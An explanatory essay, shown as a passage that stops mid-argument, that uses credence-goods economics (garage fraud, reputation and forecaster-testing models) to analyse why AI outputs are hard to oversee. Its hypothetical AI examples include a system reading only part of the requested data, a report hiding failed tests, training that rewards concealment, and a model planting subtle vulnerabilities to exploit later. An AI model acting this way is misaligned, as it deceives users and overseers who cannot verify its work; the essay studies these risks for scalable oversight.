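# Search, experience and credence goods as a model of why AI outputs are hard to evaluate

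## Three kinds of goods and three kinds of AI output

Economists sort goods and services into three classes according to when a buyer can judge their quality. She can judge a search good, such as clothes she tries on in a shop, before paying for it. She learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. With a credence good, such as medical treatment or a car repair, she may not learn it even then, and has to rely on what the seller tells her. Economists introduced the classification in the early 1970s and used it to study advertising and fraud. It also applies to the programs, reports and analyses that AI systems write, because people can check some qualities of the work at once, some only later, and some not at all.

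The analogy between an AI system and a seller is closer in some respects than in others. The AI system corresponds to the expert, the better-informed seller who diagnoses what the buyer needs and then supplies it. The buyer corresponds to the overseer, which is any person or system that judges an AI output, either to train the AI or to decide whether to use the output.

### Origins

The distinction between search and experience goes back to a 1970 article, *Information and Consumer Behavior*, by the economist Phillip Nelson. In 1974, Nelson restated it in *Advertising as Information* as a distinction between qualities of a brand. He gave the style of a dress as an example of a search quality, which consumers can determine by inspecting the brand before they buy, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality, which they can determine only afterwards. Some goods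 hardly need inspecting because everyone knows their characteristics. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) calls these "ordinary goods" and gives petrol as an example.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, quote two versions of their definition. In the first, credence qualities are "expensive to judge even after purchase". In the second, the buyer cannot evaluate them in normal use. The first version covers cases where a check exists but costs too much. A car owner could pay a second garage to take the engine apart and inspect the first garage's work, but if that costs more than the repair did, she is in practice no better off than if she had no way to check. A credence attribute is therefore a quality that the buyer cannot judge,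 or cannot afford to judge, even after use.

### One car repair, several attributes

Nelson wrote about the qualities of goods, as did Darby and Karni, but people soon began to classify whole goods instead. This shorthand is convenient, but it hides the fact that most purchases combine qualities from more than one class.

A car owner whose brakes have started to grind can read the garage's hourly rate before she hands over the keys, so the rate is a search attribute. Whether the brakes work after the repair is an experience attribute, though it takes time to learn. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) points out that a car may break down again a few weeks after a seemingly successful repair. Whether she needed new brake shoes at all is a credence attribute. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) observes that brake shoes changed too early work just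 as well as shoes that replace faulty ones. She therefore can't tell from driving the car what condition the old shoes were in.

Emons notes that someone who leaves a car at the shop in the morning and collects it in the evening cannot tell whether the mechanic worked on it at all. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the standard advice for this situation, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. This helps, though Kerschbamer and Sutter add that a dishonest garage could hand over a part from another car.

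Economists call car repair a credence good because the attribute that matters most to the buyer is a credence attribute, but the buyer can still easily judge the price and whether the brakes work. Lantzy and colleagues make the same point with a restaurant meal. A diner knows the price beforehand and the taste afterwards, but cannot verify that the kitchen used organic ingredients. *The Relative Importance of Search versus Credence Product Attributes* (Wirth, Stanton and Wiley, 2011) treats an apple's blemishes, size and flavor as search and experience attributes, and how the farmer grew it as a credence attribute.

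*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economic theory, argued that applying the concepts of search and experience to attributes instead of goods allows a single account of how consumers behave. *The Effect of Attribute Qualities on Consumer Decision Making* (1991) then reported evidence that one complex service can have search, experience and credence qualities together. Sorting by attribute is nearly essential for AI outputs. The question of whether AI-written code is a credence good has a useful answer only for specific attributes, such as the code's speed or security.

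### Two meanings of "credence good"

Darby and Karni's article gave rise to two lines of research that use the term differently, as Dulleck and colleagues explain.

In research on repairs and medicine, the buyer does not know what she needs. After a car repair, she can tell whether the car runs, but not whether a smaller job would have done as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor but gets a whole new engine. The extra quality gives the owner no added benefit, and she does not notice the difference. A better bottle of wine, by contrast, gives more pleasure, and the drinker notices. Once a repair is sufficient, the customer's satisfaction does not show whether she bought too much. In this setting, economists study undertreatment (doing too little), overtreatment (doing too much) and overcharging (billing for work not done).

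A buyer can see what the seller did and still not know whether it was necessary. In an example from Emons, a dentist's patient knows that the dentist drilled but not whether the tooth needed it. Even a bad result that the buyer feels directly can be weak evidence of bad work, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup.

Research on food labels and similar products starts from a buyer who knows exactly what she wants, and so needs no diagnosis, but never learns whether she got it. Dulleck and colleagues give the examples of organic food, tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods, and electricity from low-emission generation. These examples all concern how the product was made, and using the product gives the buyer no evidence about that. A lamp is just as bright whatever fuel the power station burns. Nelson's canned tuna has both experience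 and credence attributes, since the consumer can judge how the fish tastes but not how it was caught.

The 1973 definition covers both situations because it stresses the expense of judging. Karni's later account is narrower. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) write that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. They also consider it crucial that it is cheaper for one supplier to provide diagnosis and service together. Dulleck and colleagues also use the repair meaning, as does most of the formal theory of credence goods.

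AI systems produce both sorts of credence goods. Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI system to find out why her site is slow. The system reports that the database needs rebuilding and spends several hours rebuilding it at her expense. She notices that the site is faster but, like the driver with the new engine, doesn't know whether a simpler fix, such as changing one setting, would have worked just as well.

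Now suppose she asks the system to read all 4,000 customer complaints from the past year and summarize them. She knows exactly what she wants. But if the system reads only 300 and infers the rest, the summary may look the same, and then, like the shopper with the organic label, she can't tell by looking whether she got what she asked for.

A complete and trustworthy log of what the system did would be enough to answer the question about the complaints, but not the one about the database. The owner could follow every step of the rebuilding and still not know whether the site needed it, so she would also need somebody who can judge the diagnosis.

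### How people supervise AI systems

Developers, like customers, have to judge AI outputs. One of the main ways they do this during training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human judges, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Usually, the developer has the model write two or more answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

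All of this depends on judges who can recognize a good answer. In the July talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the difficulty as a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, which the supervisor usually cannot find out. His examples include whether a statement is true and whether a human was harmed during an AI agent's long series of actions. He thought at the time that people hired to read chatbot answers could usually tell good from bad, but he did not expect that to last as the tasks got harder.

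Scalable oversight methods aim to keep supervision reliable on tasks that the overseer cannot judge unaided. Leike describes training AI systems to help people supervise, for instance by pointing out flaws in another system's work. This approach assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. To test whether such help improves people's judgments, researchers need an independent way to find the right answer. Leike's two established ways are to run the code or experiment and see what happens, and to pay someone more expert for a better judgment. He expected both to stop working eventually, because many questions have no outcome that anyone can safely observe, and because at some point there will be no better expert to hire.

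These two checks correspond fairly well to the economists' classes. Running the code gives the overseer the kind of evidence a buyer gets from using an experience good. Hiring an expert provides a judgment about an attribute that the ordinary judge has to take on trust. When neither check is available, the attribute is a credence attribute for everyone concerned. The counterpart to the moment of purchase is when the overseer accepts the output, by rating it highly in training or by using it.

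### A program and its report

Economists classed software as a credence good before AI systems wrote much of it. Dulleck and colleagues open their article by naming the provision of software programs as a prime example, alongside medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

A concert hall manager might ask an AI system for a program that sells tickets online and a written report on what the system built, how it tested the program, and what problems remain. Some attributes of this work are search attributes, which she can check before accepting it. She can open the page, buy a trial ticket, and see that the seat disappears from the seating plan. She can also read the report and see that it is clear and covers the points she listed.

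She will find out whether the program holds up under real traffic when a popular concert goes on sale and thousands of people try to buy tickets at once. The report has experience attributes too. If it includes refund instructions, the staff will find out whether those instructions work the first time someone follows them.

The manager also wants the program to have no hidden flaw, such as one that lets an outsider copy customers' card details. She would learn of the flaw from a noisy break-in, but a quiet thief may leave no trace that she would notice. A year without trouble therefore doesn't show that the program is secure, and she can never confirm through ordinary use that it has no such flaw. An accidental flaw is as hard for her to see as a deliberate one. Leike raised the more sinister, deliberate case, in which a capable model slips in subtle security vulnerabilities that its overseers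 miss, and accumulates them until it can exploit them.

The candor of the system's report is also a credence attribute. If the system ran twelve tests, saw two fail and described only the ten that passed, the report would read smoothly and every sentence in it could be true. The user wants a full account but cannot tell whether she has one, just as a shopper who wants organic food cannot tell whether she is buying it. If the program is also three times as large as a ticket office requires, she is in the position of a car owner who cannot tell that she was sold more repairs than her car needed.

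| When the overseer can judge | Car repair | Program | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before accepting it (search) | The garage's hourly rate | It runs and sells a trial ticket | It is clear and covers the points requested |
| After using it (experience) | The brakes still work weeks later | It holds up under real traffic | Staff can follow its instructions |
| Not even after use (credence) | The old brake shoes needed replacing | It has no hidden flaw | It is candid about failed tests |

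The table describes this particular manager, since the class of an attribute depends on who is evaluating it.

### The claim to test

The central claim is that training and buying AI systems based on the attributes overseers can judge does nothing to protect the other attributes. Suppose a human judge in training sees two ticket programs that run equally well and come with equally clear reports, but only one is secure. The judge rates them the same, so the training algorithm doesn't favor the secure one. A customer choosing between two AI products based on a demonstration is in the same position.

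Training on a judge's preferences can also reward concealment. A report that mentions two failed tests makes a worse first impression than one that leaves them out, so a judge who cannot see the omission may prefer the less candid report. Training could likewise discourage any hidden quality that takes effort to supply, if that effort takes away from something the judge can see.

An unprotected quality can still be good. A model may write secure programs because it learned from secure ones, or because the care that makes a program run well also keeps out most flaws. The claim is about what happens to hidden qualities when overseers reward only the visible ones. It would be weakened if hidden qualities generally kept pace with visible ones, and supported if they fell behind. The support would be stronger if they recovered once someone found a way to check them.

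## Why inspection and reputation work for some goods and not for others

Buyers can protect themselves against bad sellers by inspecting goods before they pay, asking for a warranty, and not going back to a shop that sold them something bad. All of these defenses depend on the buyer finding out about bad quality at some point. Inspection works if she finds out before paying, and reputation works if she finds out often enough afterwards.

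### Inspecting before buying

A shop gains little by advertising this year's style of dress while stocking last year's, because the customer sees the dress before she pays. Nelson argued that this keeps the advertising of search qualities fairly honest. Shops can still exaggerate somewhat, since a customer who has traveled to the shop may buy a slightly disappointing dress to avoid another trip.

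With AI, inspection means checking an output before using it, as when a programmer runs a new function on cases whose answers she already knows.

Inspection is often imperfect. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026), buyers pay a fixed price and see only a noisy signal of quality before buying. If there is only one seller, buyers have to turn down products that look bad, because a seller who was sure of the sale would cut quality. Having more sellers helps because a seller who cuts quality is then less likely to have the best-looking product, so buyers can be less strict. But if the signals are too noisy, nobody trades, however many sellers compete.

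### Repeat purchase, brands and warranties

Nelson thought that consumers' main power over experience qualities was the choice of whether to buy a brand again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this power is enough to make sellers keep their promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces those promises, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that news of a cheated customer reaches every other customer at no cost.

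Even with such well-informed customers, sellers cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality. A firm that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it profits more by supplying bad quality once. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check in the shop. To get good quality, they have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The premium must be large enough that the firm's future profits are worth more to it than the gain from cheating once.

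These profits attract rivals, but the rivals can't win customers with a lower price, because customers would take it as a sign of low quality. Instead, firms compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a celebrity's endorsement. This spending works like collateral that the firm loses if it cheats. On this theory, the size of the celebrity's fee reassures customers, whether or not the celebrity uses the product.

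A new firm has to build its reputation first. *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition* (Darby, 1975) describes a producer who starts by selling high quality at a loss, for the price of low quality. As customers learn to come back, the producer raises the price and recovers the loss with interest.

Warranties are another remedy. Klein and Leffler expect them to be cheaper than reputation when a third party, such as a judge, can easily measure quality. A judge can establish that a washing machine doesn't run, but would struggle to do the same for a hamburger that tastes worse than promised. Darby adds that a warranty can make the buyer careless. How often a car breaks down depends partly on how its owner drives, and an owner with an unlimited warranty has less reason to drive carefully.

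For AI, the counterpart of repeat purchase is feedback from outcomes. A company whose AI-written program keeps crashing can switch to another provider, and an AI developer can use records of the crashes to train its next model.

### How much profit keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler's argument can be reduced to a short formula that includes the chance of detection. Suppose a seller saves *s* by cheating once. Customers find out with probability *d*, and if they do, the seller loses a profit of *m* in every later period. At an interest rate of *r* per period, losing *m* every period forever is equivalent to losing *m*/*r* today, because a deposit of *m*/*r* would pay *m* in interest each period. The expected loss from cheating is therefore *dm*/*r*. Honesty pays if this is at least as large as *s*, which means

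*m* ≥ *rs*/*d*.

Suppose cheating saves the seller $4 and the interest rate is 10%. If customers always find out, a profit of 40 cents per period is enough to keep the seller honest. If they find out one time in twenty, the profit must be $8 per period, twice what the seller saves by cheating.

| Chance that customers find out (*d*) | Profit needed per period (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 |
| 0.5 | $0.80 |
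| 0.05 | $8 |
| 0.01 | $40 |
| 0.001 | $400 |

The required profit grows without limit as *d* approaches zero, and at zero no profit is large enough.

For a search attribute, the buyer notices the problem before she pays, so the seller never gets the $4. For a typical experience attribute, *d* is close to one and a small profit is enough. For a credence attribute, such as the need for new brake shoes in Emons's example, *d* is close to zero. Because *d* can take any value in between, the three classes are better thought of as regions on a continuum than as separate categories.

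Reputation stops working long before *d* reaches zero, because the buyer has to be willing to pay the premium that sustains it. Klein and Leffler note that this premium may exceed what the better quality is worth to her. For example, a driver who values honest service at $20 will not pay an extra $40 to get it.

Several other things raise the required profit:

- **Slow or incomplete news.** If only half of a seller's customers hear about the cheating and leave, the profit has to be twice as large.
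- **Rare purchases.** The interest rate in the formula covers the time between purchases. If customers come back only once every ten years, 10% a year compounds to about 159%, and the required profit rises from 40 cents to about $6.40 per sale, even with certain detection.
- **A known end date.** If customers know when a firm will close, they expect it to cheat in the last period, when it has no future sales to lose. They won't pay for quality then, so the firm has nothing to lose in the period before either, and the reasoning runs back to the start. Klein and Leffler point out that reputation can still work if customers know only that the firm will close someday.

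Experiments with laboratory markets have since measured how much reputation changes sellers' behavior. Where cheating is detected too rarely for reputation to help, the theory of credence goods considers other safeguards, such as holding sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem and letting buyers verify which service they received.

### A mechanic who wants to look honest

In the cases so far, customers leave a seller only for cheating. With a credence good, they may also leave an honest seller who looks dishonest, and his efforts to avoid looking dishonest can make his service worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which this effect eliminates all the benefit of trade. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a game theory course at MIT, sets out the model as follows.

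A mechanic serves a long series of motorists, who each come once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest one shares his customers' interests. Motorists can see which repairs he did in the past, but not whether the cars needed them.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one costs her 2. At first, she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the mechanic is dishonest. A mechanic who always did the right repair would replace half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is dishonest. After eleven replacements in a row, the odds that he is dishonest are slightly above two to one, and nobody hires him.

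An honest mechanic might happen to replace ten engines in a row, all of them necessary, and then get another car that needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 from doing the right thing but loses all his future business. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 on this car but proves that he isn't the kind of mechanic who always replaces engines. Motorists will then keep hiring him, and he will gain 1 from each. At an interest rate of 10% per customer, this future work is worth 10 to him today, so he does the tune-up.

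The motorist with this car can work this out. She expects a tune-up whatever her car needs, so she doesn't hire the mechanic. He now loses his business after ten replacements instead of eleven, which gives him a reason to do a wrong tune-up after nine. The same argument applies to nine, then eight, and so on back to the first motorist, so even an honest mechanic is never hired when motorists think there is one chance in a thousand that he is dishonest.

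This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved he is honest. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some work, but Ely and Välimäki showed that his average payoff still falls toward zero as he becomes more patient. This reverses the usual effect of patience, which makes reputation work better because a patient seller cares more about future profits.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies conditions that the result depends on. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the mechanic could do to attract them must carry some risk of making him look bad. The problem persists even if later customers hear whether each repair worked, as long as that news is not perfectly accurate. It goes away if the mechanic can prove his honesty without doing the wrong repair, for instance by giving customers a large enough gift of money.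 It also goes away if customers think it likely enough that he is committed to doing the right repair whatever happens to his reputation.

Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided if customers also have long-run interests, as a taxi company with a regular garage would. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* considers motorists who see only the mechanic's recent repairs. A short enough memory also prevents the harm, but it is a less attractive remedy because it works only by leaving motorists with too little information about his record to change their decisions.

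A similar pressure could affect AI systems. If companies dropped any system that often recommended expensive repairs, the systems left in use would recommend cheap ones, whether or not those were the right repairs.

### Forecasters who know nothing

Motorists never see whether a repair was necessary. A long public record may also fail to show whether a weather forecaster knows anything, even though everyone can see whether it rained.

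*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple test that compares a forecaster's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass it by forecasting a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% whenever his forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. After 100 days, his average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the true share of rainy days, even though his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

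A stricter test, called calibration, requires rain on about 70% of the days when he forecast about 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test as well, and Sandroni proved a broader theorem in 2003. Olszewski and Sandroni then extended the result to every test that meets three conditions:

- An expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are.
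- The tester uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts that the forecaster actually made.
- The forecaster knows the test in advance.

Under these conditions, an ignorant forecaster who chooses his forecasts partly at random can be almost as likely to pass as the expert, whatever the weather and however long the record.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew the rule by which nature produces rain, he could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The minmax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that a single random strategy does nearly as well against every rule nature might follow, so he can use it without knowing the real rule.

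*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that a true expert is likely to pass and an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. The tester needs the forecaster's whole theory at the start, including what he would predict after sequences of weather that never happen. Keeping the test secret also helps, because no single strategy gives an ignorant forecaster a chance of passing all the tests that the theorem covers. Someone testing an AI forecaster could use both ideas by keeping the scoring method private and asking in advance for forecasts under conditions that may never arise.

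The first condition is the most demanding, because it protects the expert even in the worst case. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) illustrates this with a forecaster who passes if it rains after he puts the chance of rain at 50% or more, or if it stays dry after he puts it lower. In the worst case, the true chance is 50%, and an expert who knows this passes only half the time, the same as an ignorant forecaster who picks a number at random. But if the tester thinks every chance of rain from 0% to 100% is equally likely, she should expect an expert to pass three times in four, so a pass is some evidence of expertise. Stewart proved more generally that effective testing is usually possible if the tester has such prior beliefs and accepts a small probability of failing a true expert.

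The theorems therefore concern testers who assume nothing about the world, and most real testers know something about it. But Silva shows that even rational clients with prior beliefs and an unlimited record can fail to identify a fake expert. In his model, which was inspired by the oracle at Delphi, each client shares what he knows with the expert, who uses it to advise the next one. The priests at Delphi similarly heard news from influential visitors from many lands. If clients initially believe strongly enough in the expert's special gift, and the pooled information makes his advice worth the visit, he can keep his reputation forever. The clients can confirm that the advice is good, but they never learn whether the gift is real.

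## The standard model of a dishonest expert

When a buyer can never find out whether a seller cheated her, reputation gives her little protection. His prices may still protect her, because they show which service he gains most by selling. Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when prices alone keep an expert honest. They also showed that most of the conflicting conclusions of earlier models of expert fraud follow from one simple model when one or more of its assumptions fail.

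### Two problems and two treatments

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A new gasket may be enough to stop the leak, or the car may need a new cooler. The owner knows that the car leaks but not why. The model then runs as follows:

1. Each garage posts two prices, one for a new gasket and one for a new cooler.
2. The owner sees the prices and either picks a garage or stays out of the market.
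3. The mechanic examines the car and learns, without error, which repair it needs.
4. He does one of the two repairs and charges one of the two posted prices. The owner has to pay and cannot take the diagnosis elsewhere.

A new cooler stops either kind of leak, while a new gasket stops only the minor kind. The owner therefore finds out what was wrong only if she got a gasket when she needed a cooler, because then the car still leaks.

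Erlei and Meub (2026) work through the model with specific numbers in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6. The problem is serious with probability 0.5, and a buyer who stays out gets 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, and four experts compete for four buyers. The experts care only about profit, but they are honest when honesty and dishonesty would earn them the same.

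In the car example, an honest garage would spend 2 on half its customers and 6 on the other half, or 4 on average. The average visit would therefore create a gain of 6 for the owner and the garage to share.

### Three kinds of fraud

If a car's cooler leaks, undertreatment means replacing the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, overtreatment means fitting a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, and overcharging means replacing the gasket but billing for a new cooler. Overcharging only moves money from the owner to the garage, but fear of it can lead owners to put off repairs.

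Liability rules out undertreatment because it obliges the garage to fix the leak. Verifiability rules out overcharging because the owner can see which part the mechanic replaced, though not whether it needed replacing. Neither safeguard rules out overtreatment. But a mechanic who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, because he can charge the same amount for a cooler he never fitted without paying for the part. Overtreatment is therefore mainly a danger when the owner can see what the mechanic did.

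| Safeguard | Frauds still possible | Prices under competition | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Undertreatment, overtreatment, overcharging | 3 for any repair | 2 |
| Verifiability | Undertreatment, overtreatment | 3 for a gasket, 7 for a cooler | 5 |
| Liability | Overtreatment, overcharging | 5 for any repair | 5 |
| Both | Overtreatment | An average of 5, such as 4 and 6 | 5 |

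### How competition sets the prices

With neither safeguard, the mechanic earns most by replacing the gasket every time and charging the higher of his two prices. Owners expect this, so they ignore the lower price. A new gasket fixes the leak in half the cars, so it is worth 5 on average, and an owner will pay at most 3.4 for it rather than stay out. Garages undercut each other until the price reaches 3, the lowest whole number that leaves a profit. The owner gains 2 on average and the garage earns 1. Their combined gain of 3 is half the 6 that honest repairs would create, because every car with a serious leak still leaks.

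This market survives only because staying out is worth so little. If staying out were worth 3.5, owners would avoid even a garage that charged only its cost of 2, because they would gain just 3 there. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this collapse to the market for "lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

Under verifiability, the mechanic has to charge for the repair he did, so he does whichever repair has the higher mark-up (the price minus his cost). Owners can work this out from the posted prices. If the cooler has the higher mark-up, every customer gets a new cooler. The lowest profitable price is then 7, which leaves the owner a gain of 3. If the gasket has the higher mark-up, every customer gets a gasket, at a price of 3 and an average gain of 2. But if the mark-ups are equal, the mechanic has nothing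 to gain from the wrong repair. At prices of 3 and 7, he earns 1 either way. The owner pays 5 on average for a car that always works, so she gains 5. Garages with any other pattern of prices lose their customers.

A small departure from equal mark-ups can leave the owner worse off, even when it looks like a discount. If a garage cuts the price of a cooler from 7 to 6, it earns nothing on coolers but still earns 1 on gaskets. It will then fit only gaskets, and the owner's average gain falls from 5 to 2.

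Under liability, the mechanic has to stop the leak, but the owner can't see how he did it. He uses the cheapest repair that works and charges his higher price. Owners again look only at that price, so each garage in effect charges one price for every repair. Repairs cost the garage 4 on average, and competition brings the price down to 5. The garage earns 3 on a minor leak and loses 1 on a serious one. The owner gains 5, as she does under verifiability.

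With both safeguards, the only remaining problem is overtreatment, and any prices will prevent it if the mark-up on the gasket is at least as high as the mark-up on the cooler. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar arrangement in taxi fares. The meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival, so the remaining danger is a detour. A fixed charge at the start of each ride makes short rides relatively profitable, which gives the driver a reason to finish quickly and find another passenger.

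The garage makes a profit of 1 because prices are whole numbers. If garages could charge any amount, competition would bring their profit down to zero, and with either safeguard the owner would get the whole gain of 6. A garage with no competitors would also be honest under these assumptions, but it would keep the gain for itself. With verifiable repairs, it would charge 6.4 for a gasket and 10.4 for a cooler, which would leave the owner no better off than if she had stayed out.

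The model therefore implies that an expert's superior knowledge is not enough to explain fraud.

### Equal mark-ups in practice

Some real prices resemble the ones in the model. Many car repairers charge one hourly rate and bill a standard time for each job, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer interpret as possible evidence of uniform margins. Travel agents and insurance brokers earn similar margins on all their products. Health maintenance organizations, American insurers that provide medical care for a fixed fee per member, charge something closer to the model's single price under liability.

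But the model also predicts that a customer who can see which part the mechanic replaced, and who pays only if the car works, won't be cheated. Most people would still worry that a garage might sell them an engine when they needed only a fuse. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest this is because equal mark-ups would require the garage to make as much profit on a fuse as on an engine, and customers would resent paying that much for a fuse.

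A busy garage can satisfy the condition more easily. If it has more work than it can handle, an hour spent on an unnecessary engine is an hour taken from another paying customer. The garage then only needs to earn the same profit per hour on fuses as on engines, so the mark-up on the fuse can be small. The two economists therefore advise readers to choose an expert with a long queue.

Liability has practical limits too. Many illnesses have no treatment that always works, so a bad result doesn't prove that the doctor did too little. A court also cannot easily measure pain, so a patient could deny that a treatment worked and a doctor could insist that it did.

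### What happens when the assumptions fail

The honest outcome depends on three assumptions: buyers are similar, they commit to being treated once they have a diagnosis, and either liability or verifiability holds. Without liability or verifiability, the result is the undertreatment described above, or no market at all. Dropping either of the first two assumptions causes different problems.

Suppose a single garage serves equal numbers of careful drivers, who need a new cooler one time in five, and careless drivers, who need one four times in five. Repairs are verifiable, but the garage can't tell which drivers are careful. It could serve everyone honestly at a mark-up of 3.2, the most that careless drivers would accept.

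The garage earns more by offering a choice. One option is an honest diagnosis with equal mark-ups of 5.6, so a gasket is priced at 7.6 and a cooler at 11.6. The other is a new cooler for a flat 8.4, with no real diagnosis. Careful drivers would pay 8.4 on average either way, so a tiny discount is enough to draw them to the honest option. Careless drivers would pay 10.8 on average under the honest option, so they choose the flat price. The garage now earns an average of 4 per customer, and one careless driver in five gets a cooler she didn't need.

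Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar pattern in computer sales, where warehouses sell a few models cheaply and specialist dealers charge more but give advice. If buyers differ in how much they value a repair, rather than in how likely they are to need the expensive one, the same kind of pricing leads to undertreatment. Competition removes both problems because no seller then has enough market power to profit from this pricing.

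**Buyers who can leave.** The single price under liability makes owners with minor leaks subsidize those with serious ones, so a rival can undercut it on minor repairs. Suppose each diagnosis takes time and trouble worth 1 to the owner, so a repair at the single price costs her 6 in total. A new garage offers gaskets for 3 and sets its price for coolers so high that nobody would buy one there. It has no reason to lie, because liability stops it from selling a gasket for a serious leak and it earns nothing from a customer it turns away.

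An owner who tries this garage first pays 4 in total if the leak is minor. If it is serious, she pays for two diagnoses and a repair at the old price, or 7. Her average cost is 5.5, less than the 6 she would pay at another garage, so she goes to the new garage first. The other garages now see only serious leaks, lose money on each, and raise their repair price to 7. The average total cost rises to 6.5. This is higher than before anyone specialized, because half the owners now pay for a second diagnosis. No garage can return to the single price of 5, because owners would still take their minor leaks to the specialist.

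In the model, this happens if a diagnosis costs less than the probability of a minor problem times the difference between the two treatment costs, which here is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The economist Asher Wolinsky, who first described this outcome, pointed to backyard garages that do small repairs while certified dealers do everything.

When garages compete and repairs are verifiable, the right to leave does no harm, because each repair already sells for close to its own cost and a specialist has nothing to undercut. The outcome can also improve if experts differ in more than price. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) found that when some experts suit a buyer better than others, an honest market can arise if search costs are low enough.

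Equal mark-ups keep an expert honest only if buyers know the expert's costs. If coolers cost a garage 4 instead of 6, and it charges the honest-looking prices of 3 for a gasket and 7 for a cooler, it earns 1 on a gasket and 3 on a cooler, so it will fit coolers every time. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger in which some experts have lower costs for one treatment and some for the other, and buyers can't tell them apart. For all experts to be honest, each type would have to post its own equal mark-ups, but one type would then gain by copying the other's prices.

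Li and Ouyang (2016), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, studied hidden costs when buyers can refuse treatment and the expert has no competitors. Under liability alone, the expert tells the truth only because buyers often refuse the expensive treatment, which leaves some serious problems unsolved. Adding verifiability can lead the expert to overtreat minor problems, but it still improves the overall outcome because the expert fixes more of the serious ones.

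*Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (Liu and Ma, 2022) goes beyond models with only two problems by letting the buyer's loss take any value in a range. When the expert observes the loss exactly, some losses go unrepaired in every equilibrium. The ideal outcome becomes possible again if the expert can choose a coarser diagnosis with only two results.

Closer monitoring doesn't necessarily help the client either. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models an expert who is sometimes monitored and must then report his diagnosis truthfully. The treatment is verifiable, and the expert sets the prices. More monitoring makes his advice more believable but generally doesn't benefit the client, because he can charge for the extra trust. If someone else sets the prices, equal margins with full disclosure give the best overall result.

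Finally, equal mark-ups give the expert no financial reason to prefer honesty or fraud, so any other motive can determine whether the expert cheats. A mechanic who slightly enjoys seeing customers lose money will cheat them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer consider liability the more robust safeguard in theory because its predicted outcome is the same for kind, selfish and spiteful sellers. Experiments with people and language models have tested these predictions.

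### How honest experts can make matters worse

If some experts are honest even when lying would earn them more, buyers have more reason to trust what experts tell them, and a dishonest expert can profit from that trust.

In *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, Fong, Liu and Wright (2014) studied a single expert with verifiable treatments, no liability, and a client who can refuse. The leaking car illustrates how honest experts matter in this setting. Suppose the only mechanic in town is selfish, and a car owner who walks away after the diagnosis still gets 1.6. She will then pay at most 8.4 for a cooler, so the highest equal mark-up is 2.4. The mechanic could instead recommend a gasket to everyone. Since a gasket works half the time, she would pay at most 3.4 for it, which leaves him only 1.4. He earns more with equal mark-ups, and every car gets the right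 repair.

Now suppose the owner thinks there is an even chance that the mechanic always tells the truth. A selfish mechanic who recommends gaskets to everyone then looks more believable than before. Of every four customers, two meet an honest mechanic, who recommends a gasket to one of them, and two meet a selfish mechanic, who recommends a gasket to both. Two of these three recommendations are right, so a recommended gasket is worth about 6.7 to the owner, and she will pay almost 5.1 for it.

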